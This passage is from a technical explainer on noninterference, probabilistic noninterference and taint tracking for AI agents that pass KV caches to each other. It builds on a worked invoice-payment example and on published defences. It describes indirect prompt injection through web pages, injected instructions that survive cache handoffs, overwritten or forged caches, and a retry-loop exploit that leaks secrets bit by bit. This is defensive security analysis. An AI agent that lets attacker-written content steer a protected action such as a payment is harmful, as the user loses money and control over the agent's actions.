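# Noninterference and taint tracking for AI agents that hand over KV caches

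## How agents hand over KV caches, and which outputs must stay clean

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in steps, reading documents, calling tools such as a web browser, and acting on the results. Several agents often share one job and usually pass work to each other as text. Since about 2025, researchers have also built systems in which an agent hands over its KV cache (key-value cache), the intermediate numbers that the model computed while reading and stores to avoid recomputing them. The receiving agent continues from those numbers roughly as if it had done the reading itself.

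Handing over a cache is usually faster than sending a text message and often gives more accurate results, but it makes an old security problem harder. An agent may read a web page that an attacker wrote, and the cache it hands over then carries the page's influence in a form no human can check by eye. If the receiving agent fills in a payment, the attacker should not be able to influence the account number.

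Information-flow control, the branch of computer security that studies what a piece of data can influence, has two main tools for such a requirement. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, holds when changing the attacker's input leaves the protected output unchanged. Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources and passes the mark on to whatever a program computes from it. Both come from ordinary software, where a typical step reads a few variables. They are harder to apply to a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, mostly because it mixes each piece of text with all the text before it.

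### What one cache entry is

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model that many of the handoff experiments use, has 36 of them. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, which researchers call a hidden state, and let $h_i^{(0)}$ be the embedding. Each layer multiplies the incoming hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

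$$q_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)}W_Q^{(\ell)}, \qquad k_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)}W_K^{(\ell)}, \qquad v_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)}W_V^{(\ell)}$$

The layer then compares the query at position $i$ with the key of every position up to $i$, and mixes the values in proportion to the match. This is attention. Leaving out the layer index, and with $d$ for the length of a key:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

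The weights $a_{ij}$ are all positive and sum to one, though many are tiny. The layer multiplies the mixture $o_i$ by one more matrix, adds the product to the hidden state, runs the result through a small feed-forward network, and passes $h_i^{(\ell)}$ to the next layer. Real models run several of these attention computations (the "heads") in parallel and rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, so that word order affects the result.

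The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention causal, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Later text therefore doesn't change the key and value at position $i$, and the model can store them in a KV cache. One cache entry is the pair $(k_i^{(\ell)}, v_i^{(\ell)})$ for one position in one layer. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath et al., 2026) gives the cache size for Qwen3-8B as 144 KiB per position across all layers, which is 4 KiB per entry.

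In the first layer, a word's cache entry depends only on the word and its position. From the second layer on, the model computes keys and values from hidden states that already contain information from all the earlier text, so the same word gets different entries after a different opening.

Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole given text in parallel, fills the cache, and produces the first new token. In decode it generates the rest one at a time. At each step it turns the latest hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, $\mathrm{softmax}(h_t W_{\text{out}})$, picks one, and appends that token's keys and values to the cache:

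$$K \leftarrow [K_{\le t};\,K_{t+1}], \qquad V \leftarrow [V_{\le t};\,V_{t+1}]$$

During decoding, the model's only inputs are the current token and the cache, which is why one agent can continue from another's cache. In *Agent Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that continuing from agent A's cache should give about the same distribution over outputs as continuing from the text that produced it, provided both agents run the same model with the same positional encoding.

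### What a handoff replaces

When agent A sends agent B a text message, A has to decode it token by token and B has to prefill it again. A message is also much shorter than what A read, so it leaves things out. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen methods for passing internal state between agents, adds that a token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the raw capacity of a single hidden state exceeds 40,000 bits.

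A's cache is a fixed function of the tokens in A's context, so it cannot hold more information than they do. The capacity argument is therefore weaker than it seems. A cache can carry more information than a short summary of what A read, but compared with the full text, it only saves the work of processing that text again. The difference between a cache and a summary matters a good deal for security, because a full cache gives B everything A read, including hostile passages that a summary might have dropped.

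### Copies of one model

The simplest handoff runs between two copies of the same model. In *Agent Primitives*, A finishes its work and the system joins A's cache to the cache of B's own system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), layer by layer:

$$\tilde K^{B} = [K^{B}_{\text{prompt}};\,K^{A}], \qquad \tilde V^{B} = [V^{B}_{\text{prompt}};\,V^{A}]$$

Both caches number their positions from 1, so the system rotates A's keys further to shift their positions by the length of B's prompt. B then decodes from the joined cache. On eight benchmarks, Jin and colleagues measured accuracy 12.0 to 16.5% higher than that of single agents. The system needed roughly a quarter to a third of the tokens and waiting time of agent teams that exchange text.

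B may need only part of A's cache. In *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025), A prefills a document without generating any text, and the system sends B the cache entries from selected layers. It chooses the layers that draw the most attention, with a preference for the middle of the stack. *KVComm* found that sending as few as 30% of the layers gave results comparable to giving one model both the document and the question, while cutting computation by a factor of 2.5 to 6. The method also works when A and B are differently fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

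### Latent steps that produce no text

A can also think before it hands over, without writing anything down. In LatentMAS, the system of Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, A takes its last hidden state and feeds it back in as the next input, in the place where the embedding of a generated token would go. A fixed matrix first brings the vector into the range of ordinary embeddings:

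$$e_{t+1} = h_t W_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}W_{\text{in}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the input embeddings and $W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix, the nearest thing to an inverse. In the experiments, A repeats this for up to 80 steps. Each step adds a position to the cache with a key and value in every layer but no corresponding token. Because these positions have no tokens, nobody can print them as text and a text filter cannot check them.

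The system puts agent A's KV cache in front of agent B's. B adds its own latent steps and passes the combined cache to the next agent, so the cache grows at every handoff. In a common arrangement, a planner, a critic and a refiner all work this way, and only the last agent, the solver, writes text.

LatentMAS reports up to 14.6% higher accuracy than text, answers 4 to 4.3 times as fast, and 70.8 to 83.7% fewer output tokens. The speed gain looks more reliable than the accuracy gain, which averages 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points according to Rossi and colleagues. On one easy science benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with latent messages than with text (98.8% against 99.1%).

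Full caches scale badly, however. Rossi and colleagues had three agents read different Wikipedia pages, at least 40,000 tokens each, for a fourth agent to combine. At 144 KiB per position, the caches come to nearly 18 GB, and on every task they left the receiving agent too little room to write its answer. Rossi and colleagues therefore let B describe what it needs and have A send only the positions that receive attention from that description. With a quarter of the positions, Qwen3-8B answered 55.3% of questions correctly, compared with 40.7% when the agents passed text, and it was 3.2 times as fast. A sends one vector per position, from which B computes its own keys and values. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, kept every position but sent only one layer. This reduced the traffic by a factor of 28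 to 36, and accuracy rose on several benchmarks.

### Translation for a different model

Only the model that produced a cache can use it directly. Models differ in number of layers, vector size and head layout, and even when these match, the numbers represent different things. A handoff between different models therefore needs a translator, normally a small neural network that engineers train without changing either language model.

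In Cache-to-Cache, the method of Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, both models read the same text. For each layer $n$ of the receiving model, a trained "fuser" $\mathcal{F}_n$ takes that layer's cache $C_n$ and the matching layer $C^{S}$ of the sender's cache, and adds a correction:

$$C_n^{\text{fused}} = C_n + \mathcal{F}_n\left(C_n,\,C^{S}_{\mathcal{G}(n)}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ says which sender layer goes with which receiver layer. The results were 3.1 to 5.4% more accurate than text on average and 2.5 times as fast. A breakdown for one pair of very small models shows where the time goes. A text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, and the sender spent 1,312 of them writing its message. The cache exchange took 445 milliseconds, of which the fusion accounted for 90.

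Later translators don't need the receiver to read the text itself. In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) translated caches among small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and kept 95.0% of the accuracy that the target model reached when it read the text. Gutfreund's *Swarm Telepathy* (2026), tested on 12 models from 6 families, lets the receiver skip prefill of the context. Combined with cache compression, it beat text by an average of 40% in accuracy and a factor of four in speed.

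### Research and deployed practice

Companies routinely move KV caches between machines for a different purpose. NVIDIA, describing its Dynamo serving software, reports that after the first call of a coding session, 85 to 97% of what each later call needs is already in the cache. Large installations often run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, and send the cache from the first group to the second. When a lead agent starts four subagents with the same instructions and tool descriptions, the servers can compute that shared opening once, and all four can load it. In September, vLLM (2026), an open-source serving project, listed managing caches in this way as one of three main challenges in serving agents. In October, Dhanani, Li and Chung (2026), in *Session-Aware Agentic Inference with NVIDIA Dynamo*, still described the index that lets a router find reusable caches in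 shared storage as experimental.

Liu's survey separates this reuse of known text from latent messages, a distinction that also matters for security. The server knows the token sequence behind a reused cache and uses it to look the cache up, so anyone who doubts an entry can recompute it from the text. When a message is made of latent steps or translated entries, the receiver has no such text to recompute it from.

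As of late 2026, agents pass KV caches to each other mostly in research. The published experiments use open models because the method needs access to the model's internals, and these models typically have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments test question answering, mathematics and code, and seldom involve agents that spend money or send mail.

### The running example: a payment in twelve positions

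Suppose a user asks agent A to arrange payment of a supplier's invoice and gives the account number in the request. A reads the supplier's web page to find out what the invoice is for, and makes some notes. A's context has only twelve positions, far fewer than any real one, so that the example is easy to follow by hand.

| Positions | Content | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | System prompt | The operator |
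| 4–5 | Request, with the account number | The user |
| 6–9 | Web page | Possibly an attacker |
| 10–12 | A's notes | Agent A, after reading all of the above |

Agent A hands its whole cache to agent B. On Qwen3-8B, the cache would hold 12 positions × 36 layers = 432 entries, about 1.7 MiB. B's instructions start at position 13, and B fills in a payment form with two fields, an account and a memo.

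The account must be clean, meaning that the account number must be the same whatever the attacker writes at positions 6 to 9. The memo need not be clean. Its description of the purchase comes from the web page, and a misleading memo does little harm.

A clean field can still be wrong, for example if the user mistypes the account number. Requiring the field to be clean makes sense only because the account number comes from the user. If the user had told A to look it up on the page, no system could do that and keep the field independent of the page, so somebody would have to decide to trust the page for that one purpose.

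With a text handoff, B might receive the account on one line and the memo on another, and a programmer could take the account directly from the user's request. With a cache handoff, B computes each digit of the account by attending to all twelve positions, including the web page's. Deleting positions 6 to 9 before the handoff would not remove the page's influence, because A attended to the page while writing its notes and computing their entries. Causal attention guarantees that the page could not affect positions 1 to 5, which A computed before reaching it.

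### Three attackers

The attacker who matters most here can only write text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as hiding instructions in outside content so that a language model follows them during normal operation. The attack works because applications put the developer's instructions and other people's data into one stream of text, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. The attacker needs no special access. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) lists commenters, reviewers, forum users, third-party sellers and advertisers, all on websites whose operators are honest. *CounterSteer* (2026) makes the usual assumption that the attacker controls what tools return but cannot tamper with the system prompt, the user's request, the tool definitions or the machines. In the example, this attacker chooses the tokens at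 positions 6 to 9, and all later computation runs as designed.

*CounterSteer* also separates two grades of damage, much as the payment example separates two fields. An attack counts as a compromise if it puts attacker-chosen content into an argument the attacker targeted, in a call the agent should be making. If injected text leaks into some other legitimate call, that counts only as contamination. The payment example sets its rules by field, regardless of the attacker's aim, so the account must be free of even accidental influence, while the memo may contain anything the attacker likes.

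A cache handoff may well help this attacker. Jin and colleagues placed an extra instruction, to answer in Chinese, in the middle of long documents and checked whether it survived the transfer between agents. The receiving agent followed it in 73.3% of cases after a cache handoff and in 15.6% after a text message. When the instruction was at the beginning or end of the document, the two rates were close. The instruction was harmless, and Jin and colleagues count the higher rate as a strength. That is true when the instruction comes from the user, but the experiment gives no reason to expect different results for an attacker's instruction.

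A stronger attacker controls the sending agent. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies a team in which several specialists each send a coordinator a short readable statement along with a full cache, about 279 MB per question. The weakest attacker in the study can only make the specialist lie in its text. A more capable one can overwrite the specialist's cache entries while the readable statement stays plausible, and the most capable can also use the coordinator's weights to search for the most damaging changes. In the payment example, either of the last two attackers could change any of the twelve positions, including the user's request, so the argument that positions 1 to 5 are safe no longer holds.

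The remaining attacker sits between A and B and alters the cache after an honest A has produced it. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) lists three possible attacks: changing entries, forging a whole cache, and replaying a genuine one from an earlier task. It notes that current frameworks for latent communication have no built-in check against any of them. A familiar cryptographic remedy is for A to attach a message authentication code, a short checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute, so that B can reject any cache that does not match.

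That check protects against tampering in transit as long as the key stays secret. It doesn't protect against a compromised A, which will sign whatever it sends. It also doesn't help against an attacker who only wrote the web page. In that case, A computed every entry correctly and nobody altered the cache in transit, but the account number may still depend on positions 6 to 9.

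## Noninterference: what it means for an output to be unaffected

Enforcing or testing the rule that the account number must not depend on the web page requires an exact definition of "depend". The second run in the comparison can either omit the attacker's input or replace it. For a transformer, these are different tests, and random sampling complicates both.

### The 1982 definition

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a system as a state machine that several users share. A user can be a person or a program. The machine has a set of users $U$, states $S$, commands $C$ and outputs $Out$, together with

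- a starting state $s_0$,
- a function $do(s,u,c)$, which gives the next state when user $u$ issues command $c$ in state $s$, and
- a function $out(s,u)$, which gives what user $u$ sees in state $s$.

A history $w$ is a sequence of user-command pairs. Write $[\![w]\!]$ for the state that the machine reaches from $s_0$ after $w$, and $[\![w]\!]_u = out([\![w]\!],u)$ for what $u$ then sees. For a group $G$ of users, the purge $P_G(w)$ is what remains of the history after deleting every pair whose user belongs to $G$. Group $G$ does not interfere with group $G'$ if

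$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![P_G(w)]\!]_u \qquad \text{for every history } w \text{ and every } u \in G'$$

Noninterference means that the members of $G'$ see exactly what they would have seen if the members of $G$ had never done anything. For example, suppose that other users' commands to create, change or delete a file $F$ do not interfere with user $u$. If $F$ did not exist at the start, the system will keep reporting to $u$ that it does not exist, whatever the other users have done.

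Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of noninterference assertions, each specifying who must not affect whom and, if necessary, through which commands. They chose this definition partly to avoid a weakness of information-flow analysis, which chains together every potential flow and so must examine many cases that cannot occur.

In the payment example, the machine covers both agents and the state includes their caches. Its users are the operator, the requester (the person who wants the invoice paid), the page's author and the payment service. The history has five steps:

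1. The operator supplies the system prompt.
2. The requester supplies the request, with the account number.
3. The page's author supplies the page.
4. The operator's software tells A to write notes.
5. The operator's software tells B to fill in the form.

The payment service sees only the account field. To apply the definition, let $G$ contain the page's author and $G'$ the payment service. The purge deletes step 3, and the machine runs again from the beginning. A now writes its notes without reading any page, and B fills in the form from a shorter cache. Cutting positions 6 to 9 out of a finished cache would be different, because it would leave the notes that A computed after reading the page.

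Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists among the model's implicit assumptions that the starting state holds nothing sensitive and that information comes in only through commands. The corresponding assumption here is that no attacker has influenced the starting state, and cache handoffs can easily break it. If an engineer models agent B alone and takes A's cache as $s_0$, the page's author never issues a command to B, so the purge deletes nothing and B satisfies the definition whatever the cache contains. The model therefore has to begin before A reads the page.

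### Replacing the page instead of deleting it

Most current work replaces the attacker's input instead of deleting it. *Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026) defines noninterference for secrets as the requirement that two runs of a program produce equal public outputs if they differ only in their secret inputs. Stephen Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, traces this form to Cohen's 1976 definition of strong dependency.

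*Violet* illustrates the definition with two small programs that start from a secret number $h$. The first copies $h$ into $v$, adds $h$ and $v$, and outputs the remainder after division by 2. The sum is always even, so the output is always 0, and the program is noninterfering although it reads the secret twice. The second program sets $v$ to 0 instead, so it outputs 0 for an even secret and 1 for an odd one, and therefore interferes. Noninterference depends only on how the output varies with the secret, regardless of which data the program uses to compute it.

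Keeping an attacker's influence out is the mirror image of keeping secrets in. Kenneth Biba developed rules for it in the 1970s by reversing the military rules for secrecy. Under his strictest rules, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and change only data no more trustworthy than itself, so information cannot flow from a less trusted source to a more trusted destination. Expressed as noninterference, this means that untrusted input must not affect trusted output. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* calls the amount of untrusted information that gets through contamination, and describes it as the dual of leakage of secrets.

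Write $f(x,p)$ for the account number that B fills in, where $x$ stands for everything the operator and the requester supplied and $p$ for the page. For now, assume that B's answer involves no chance. The two forms are then

$$\text{purge: } f(x,p) = f(x,\varnothing) \qquad\qquad \text{two runs: } f(x,p) = f(x,p')$$

for every $x$ and all pages $p$ and $p'$, where $\varnothing$ means no page at all. If the purge form holds, the two-run form follows, because $f(x,p)$ and $f(x,p')$ both equal $f(x,\varnothing)$. The reverse also holds as long as the empty page counts as one of the possible pages. The forms come apart when the two runs may use only pages of equal length, which is the natural way to run the comparison on a transformer.

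The table shows why the restriction is tempting. It assumes that A's notes always take three positions.

| Run | Page | A's notes | B's first position | Distance back to position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 6–9 | 10–12 | 13 | 8 |
| Page deleted | none | 6–8 | 9 | 4 |
| Another page of four tokens | 6–9 | 10–12 | 13 | 8 |

Deleting the page moves everything after it four positions earlier. The rotation by position makes the match between a query and a key depend on how far apart they are, and B's first token is now half as far from the account number. Deletion also removes terms from the sum in the attention formula. If B's first token gave equal weight to every position up to its own, each would get 1/13 with the page and 1/9 without it. B's internal numbers would therefore change even if the page consisted of blanks. When the purge changes the account number, the cause may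 be something the attacker wrote or only the four missing positions.

Swapping the page for another of the same length removes that ambiguity but gives a weaker guarantee. For example, a program might print the requester's account number when the context has exactly twelve positions and an error message otherwise. This program passes every equal-length swap but fails the purge. A real attacker can usually choose the page's length as well as its content, so a system that relies on equal-length comparisons has to fix the length itself, for instance by padding or cutting every page to the same number of tokens.

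The two forms give the same result for positions 1 to 5, which come before the page, because the cache entries there are the same with this page, another page, or no page.

### Outputs drawn at random

A language model usually samples its next token, so two runs can differ when nobody has changed anything. *AgentSecBench* (2026), which adapts noninterference to agents, handles this by treating the model's randomness as one more input, next to the trusted instructions and the untrusted text. One can then either hold the random draws fixed and compare single outputs, or let them vary and compare distributions. The second option gives probabilistic noninterference:

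$$\Pr[\text{account} = a \mid x, p] \;=\; \Pr[\text{account} = a \mid x, p'] \qquad \text{for every account } a$$

Suppose B picks the right account with probability 0.98 after one page and 0.95 after another. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives the same answer both times. (An account number with probability 0.95 as a whole has at least that probability at each digit, so greedy decoding never leaves it.) With greedy decoding, this pair of pages reveals no interference. With sampling, it does. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is the statistical distance

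$$\Delta(\mu,\nu) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |\mu(a) - \nu(a)|$$

If all wrong accounts count as one outcome, the distance is $\tfrac12(0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03$. In a thousand payments, the expected number of wrong ones is 50 instead of 20. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the right account if the number is below 0.98, or below 0.95 after the second page. Given the same draw, the two runs disagree only when the number falls between 0.95 and 0.98, which happens 3% of the time.

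Greedy decoding therefore hides small influences without removing them. A third page might make another account more probable than the right one, and the output would then switch to that account.

Equal outputs for every fixed draw imply equal distributions, but the converse is false. A third program in *Violet* sets $v$ to a random bit before computing the remainder of $h + v$ divided by 2. For a fixed $v$, the output changes with $h$. But if the bit is fair and nobody knows it in advance, the output is 0 half the time and 1 half the time for every $h$, so whoever chooses $h$ gains no control over it. An attacker who could predict the bit could choose $h$ to get either output. The distributional form is therefore appropriate only if the attacker cannot guess the random draws.

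A definition based only on which outputs are possible would be useless here. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no stated probabilities. Its possible outputs are the same for either value of the secret, but a version that always outputs the secret bit is still permitted. Language models have a similar problem because the softmax gives every token a positive probability. With plain sampling, every account number is possible after every page, so the definition is satisfied even when an attacker has lowered the probability of the right account from 0.98 to almost zero.

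### Agents that sometimes give no answer

An agent may also loop, crash, or hit a safeguard that stops it. The probabilities of its answers then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that it gives no answer. Most enforceable versions of noninterference let the attacker influence whether the program finishes, but nothing else. For programs without randomness, this means that whenever both runs finish, their protected outputs agree.

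Randomness makes noninterference harder to define. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report that they first tried the obvious definition, equal probabilities among the runs that finish, and found it incorrect. Suppose the requester has two accounts and B picks each with probability 0.5. A hostile page makes B hang whenever B picks the first. The page has influenced only whether B finishes, which the definition is supposed to allow, but all finished runs now use the second account, so the probabilities among them have changed from 50:50 to 0:100.

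Garby and colleagues replaced equality with compatibility. Two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, either of which may have some probability missing, are compatible if a third one, $\omega$, is at least as large as both at every outcome and still adds up to at most one:

$$\mu \smile \nu \;\iff\; \exists\,\omega:\;\; \mu(a) \le \omega(a),\;\; \nu(a) \le \omega(a) \;\text{ for all } a, \quad \sum_a \omega(a) \le 1$$

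Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI) requires that any two inputs differing only in what the attacker controls produce compatible output distributions. Compatible means that the distributions could become equal if each run finished more often.

To check compatibility, take the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome and add them up. In this case the total is exactly one:

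| | Right account | Wrong account | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After page 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| After page 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Larger of the two | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |

So this pair passes. The earlier pair, 0.98 and 0.02 against 0.95 and 0.05, fails because the larger values, 0.98 and 0.05, add up to 1.03. When both runs always finish, each run's probabilities add up to 1, so the runs are compatible only if their probabilities are equal.

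The definition also limits how far the outputs can differ. Write $\mathrm{div}(\mu)$ for the missing probability. Since $|a-b| = 2\max(a,b) - a - b$, and the maxima add up to at most one,

$$\Delta(\mu,\nu) = \tfrac12\Big(2\sum_a \max(\mu(a),\nu(a)) - \sum_a\mu(a) - \sum_a\nu(a)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu)+\mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}$$

The difference is at most the average probability of no answer. In the table, the difference and this average are both 0.04, so the bound can be exact. The difference could be as large as 0.1 for an agent that fails in a tenth of its runs, but an attacker has almost no influence over an agent that almost always finishes.

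Whether the allowance is harmless depends on the software around the agent. If a script restarts B until it gets an answer, the page in effect forces the choice of the second account by making B hang on the first. Garby and colleagues found an untracked retry loop of this kind around CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, and showed that an attacker could use it to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

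They also gave a computer-checked proof that every program in LLMbda, their small language for writing agents, satisfies TIPNI. The theorem holds however the language model behaves, but it protects only outputs that the system has not labelled untrusted. In LLMbda, an answer takes on the label of the whole conversation that produced it, so an account number that B generated after reading the page would be labelled untrusted, and the theorem would not cover it.

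### Access control, refusal and missing words

Noninterference is easy to confuse with more familiar safeguards such as access control, which restricts who may perform which operations on which resources. B needs permission to use the payment form, and the operator may add a list of approved payees. If the page causes B to pay a different supplier who is also on the list, B has stayed within its permissions at every step, but the attacker has still chosen the account. Conversely, an agent with far too many permissions is noninterfering if it behaves the same way whatever the page contains.

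A model that refuses to obey injected instructions gives a different kind of protection from noninterference. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires every action to trace back to an authenticated user's instruction, and it sets separate requirements for the data in tool calls and for the agent's judgment. A page with no instructions could still move B's probability from 0.98 to 0.95, for instance by mentioning a similar number, and B would have nothing to refuse. A refusal can also be interference. If B submits a form with a blank account field after a suspicious page and a complete one after a harmless page, the attacker has changed the field. Most people would prefer the blank field to a wrong payment, but the attacker can now block payments at will. If B stopped without submitting the form, the case would pass under TIPNI, which allows a missing answer.

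Searching the output, or B's context, for the attacker's words also doesn't settle whether the output was affected. B can copy a wrong account number from the requester's own message because something on the attacker's page led it there. The influence can also come from a cache whose source text is gone, as in the paired runs of *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), where both agents receive the same tokens and only the retained caches differ. A text search can also find a match when the attacker had no influence. If the attacker's page happens to show the correct account number, that number will appear in the output, but it would have appeared there anyway.

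### What a test can show

For every safeguard here except noninterference, a reader can check a record of one run to see whether it held, such as whether B had the right to submit the form, whether it followed the injected instruction, or whether the attacker's words appear. Noninterference cannot be checked this way, because a log in which B pays the right account is consistent both with an agent that ignores the page and with one that would have paid someone else after reading a different page.

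Clarkson and Schneider turned this observation into a general theory. They call a requirement on individual runs, such as access control, a trace property. A requirement on the whole set of runs that a system can produce is a hyperproperty. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs exist. For a deterministic system, any violation can be shown with two finite runs that have the same trusted input but different untrusted inputs and different protected outputs. Researchers call such requirements 2-safety. Noninterference can therefore be proved by running two copies of the program side by side with equal trusted inputs and showing that their protected outputs stay equal whatever the untrusted inputs are. This turns the requirement on pairs of runs into an ordinary requirement on single runs of the doubled program.

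A test can therefore refute noninterference but not establish it. One pair of pages with two different account numbers is enough to refute it. Establishing it would require testing every page for every request, and with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to fill just four positions for a single request. If a thousand attacks fail, those thousand texts did not change the output, but a better attack might. A proof has to come from the structure of the computation. For example, positions 1 to 5 cannot depend on the page because of the condition $j \le i$ in the attention formula, and this argument covers every page at once.

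With sampling, even refuting noninterference takes more work. Different answers from two single runs don't prove interference, since the same page could have produced both. To tell 0.98 from 0.95 by counting wrong payments, a tester needs roughly 600 runs per page for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A tester with access to the model's internals can instead feed B the right account number digit by digit, read off the probability the model assigns to each digit, and multiply those probabilities. This takes one pass per page, although the tester still has to rule out rounding differences, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Cache handoffs require the same access, so this method is available wherever agents use them.

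In Clarkson and Schneider's model, a record of a run can include the probabilities of its steps. A finite set of such records can refute probabilistic noninterference if the system has finitely many states. If it has infinitely many, a finite set might not be enough, because unobserved states could still make the probabilities equal. A language model with a fixed maximum context and finite-precision numbers has an enormous but finite number of states.

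### Whether the demand is too strict

An agent reads web pages in order to act on them, so requiring that pages have no effect may seem self-defeating. Ascari and colleagues make a similar point about programs, writing that total separation is rarely the goal in practice and that only a few programs can achieve pure noninterference.

The usual reply is that the requirement need only cover chosen outputs. This was already true in 1982, when a policy was a list of assertions about who must not affect whom. The payment example has one assertion, about the account, so the memo can depend on the whole page. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing agents' long-term memory, describes a scheme called TMA-NM that makes the same division. TMA-NM lets untrusted memories inform an agent's responses but constrains its consequential actions. *PerMIT* itself goes further and shows the protected agent only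 an opaque placeholder for an untrusted memory until someone approves its release. Under its theorem, if two runs have the same user input, the same random draws and the same information displayed to the user, the agent's observable behaviour is also the same. The attacker can still influence what is displayed, including a preview that persuades the user to approve something harmful.

In some tasks, the page must affect even the protected field. The requester might have one account in euros and one in dollars, and want A to find out which currency the invoice uses. For such cases, *Violet* offers a conditional form of noninterference, which holds fixed the one fact that the page may contribute, here the currency, and requires that nothing else about the page affect the field. All pages that quote euros must then lead to the same account. The attacker can still choose between the requester's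 two accounts by lying about the currency, but cannot introduce a third.

Other proposals loosen the comparison itself. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* requires that an agent's decisions not change under manipulation irrelevant to the task, meaning manipulation that would not change a correct reasoner's answer. For example, self-promotion inserted into a scientific paper should not affect a review of it. This is closer to what people want from an agent, but applying it requires knowing the correct answer, whereas plain noninterference requires knowing only who wrote what. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) avoids judging relevance. It compares an agent that makes the injected calls with a reference agent that carries out its plan unchanged, under the same monitor, and counts only the requests the monitor lets through.

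For high-stakes fields like the account number, the reply meets the objection, since the page has nothing useful to add.

The page can still affect the field we choose to protect, because B attends to the whole cache. If the form puts the memo first, B also attends to the memo it has just written, so the page can affect the protected field through the memo, which is allowed to depend on the page.

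## Labels and taint tracking, in programs and in agents that exchange text

Noninterference compares many runs, but software about to pay an invoice has only the current one. Taint tracking labels each value within that single run and checks the account number's label just before the payment. How the system computed the labels determines whether a passing check means that the account number is clean.

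### Labels and how they combine

Most systems still combine labels by the rules that Dorothy Denning published in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. There is a set of labels, an order on them, written $\sqsubseteq$ and read as "may flow to", and a join, written $\sqcup$. The join of two labels is the lowest label that both may flow to, and anything computed from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels. With only trusted (T) and untrusted (U), the order is $T \sqsubseteq U$: trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. The join is then

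$$T\sqcup T=T, \qquad T\sqcup U = U\sqcup T = U\sqcup U = U$$

so a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

A label can also be the set of people who may have written the data. The join of two labels is then their union. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains this with two documents, one that users A, B and C can write to and another that B, C and D can write to. Any of the four may have contributed to a text that combines both. In the payment example, the system prompt has the label {operator}, the request {requester}, and the web page {page's author}. Agent A's notes get all three names because it read all three texts first. The account field accepts only labels contained in {operator, requester}.

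Sets of writers hold more information than T and U. If the operator later decides to trust this one supplier's page, only the rule at the account field has to change. A plain U would not identify which untrusted source the data came from. For secrets, the same scheme uses sets of permitted readers, and the join is their intersection, since only someone allowed to read both inputs may read the result.

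A join is never lower than either of its inputs, so further computation can't turn untrusted data into trusted data. A label comes down only if somebody deliberately lowers it.

### Tracking labels line by line

Taint tracking became a practical security tool in the 2000s. *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) introduced TaintCheck, which caught attacks that overwrite a running program's control data, such as the address it will jump to next. One component marked all data from the network as tainted, another followed the marks from instruction to instruction, and a third raised an alarm when the program was about to use tainted data as a jump address. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) generalized this division into a taint policy, which specifies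 how taint enters a program (the sources), how it spreads as instructions execute (propagation), and what the system checks before a sensitive operation (the sinks).

The payment example, written as an ordinary program without a language model, needs five lines:

| Line | Statement | Role | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `request = read_request()` | Source | request: T |
| 2 | `page = read_page()` | Source | page: U |
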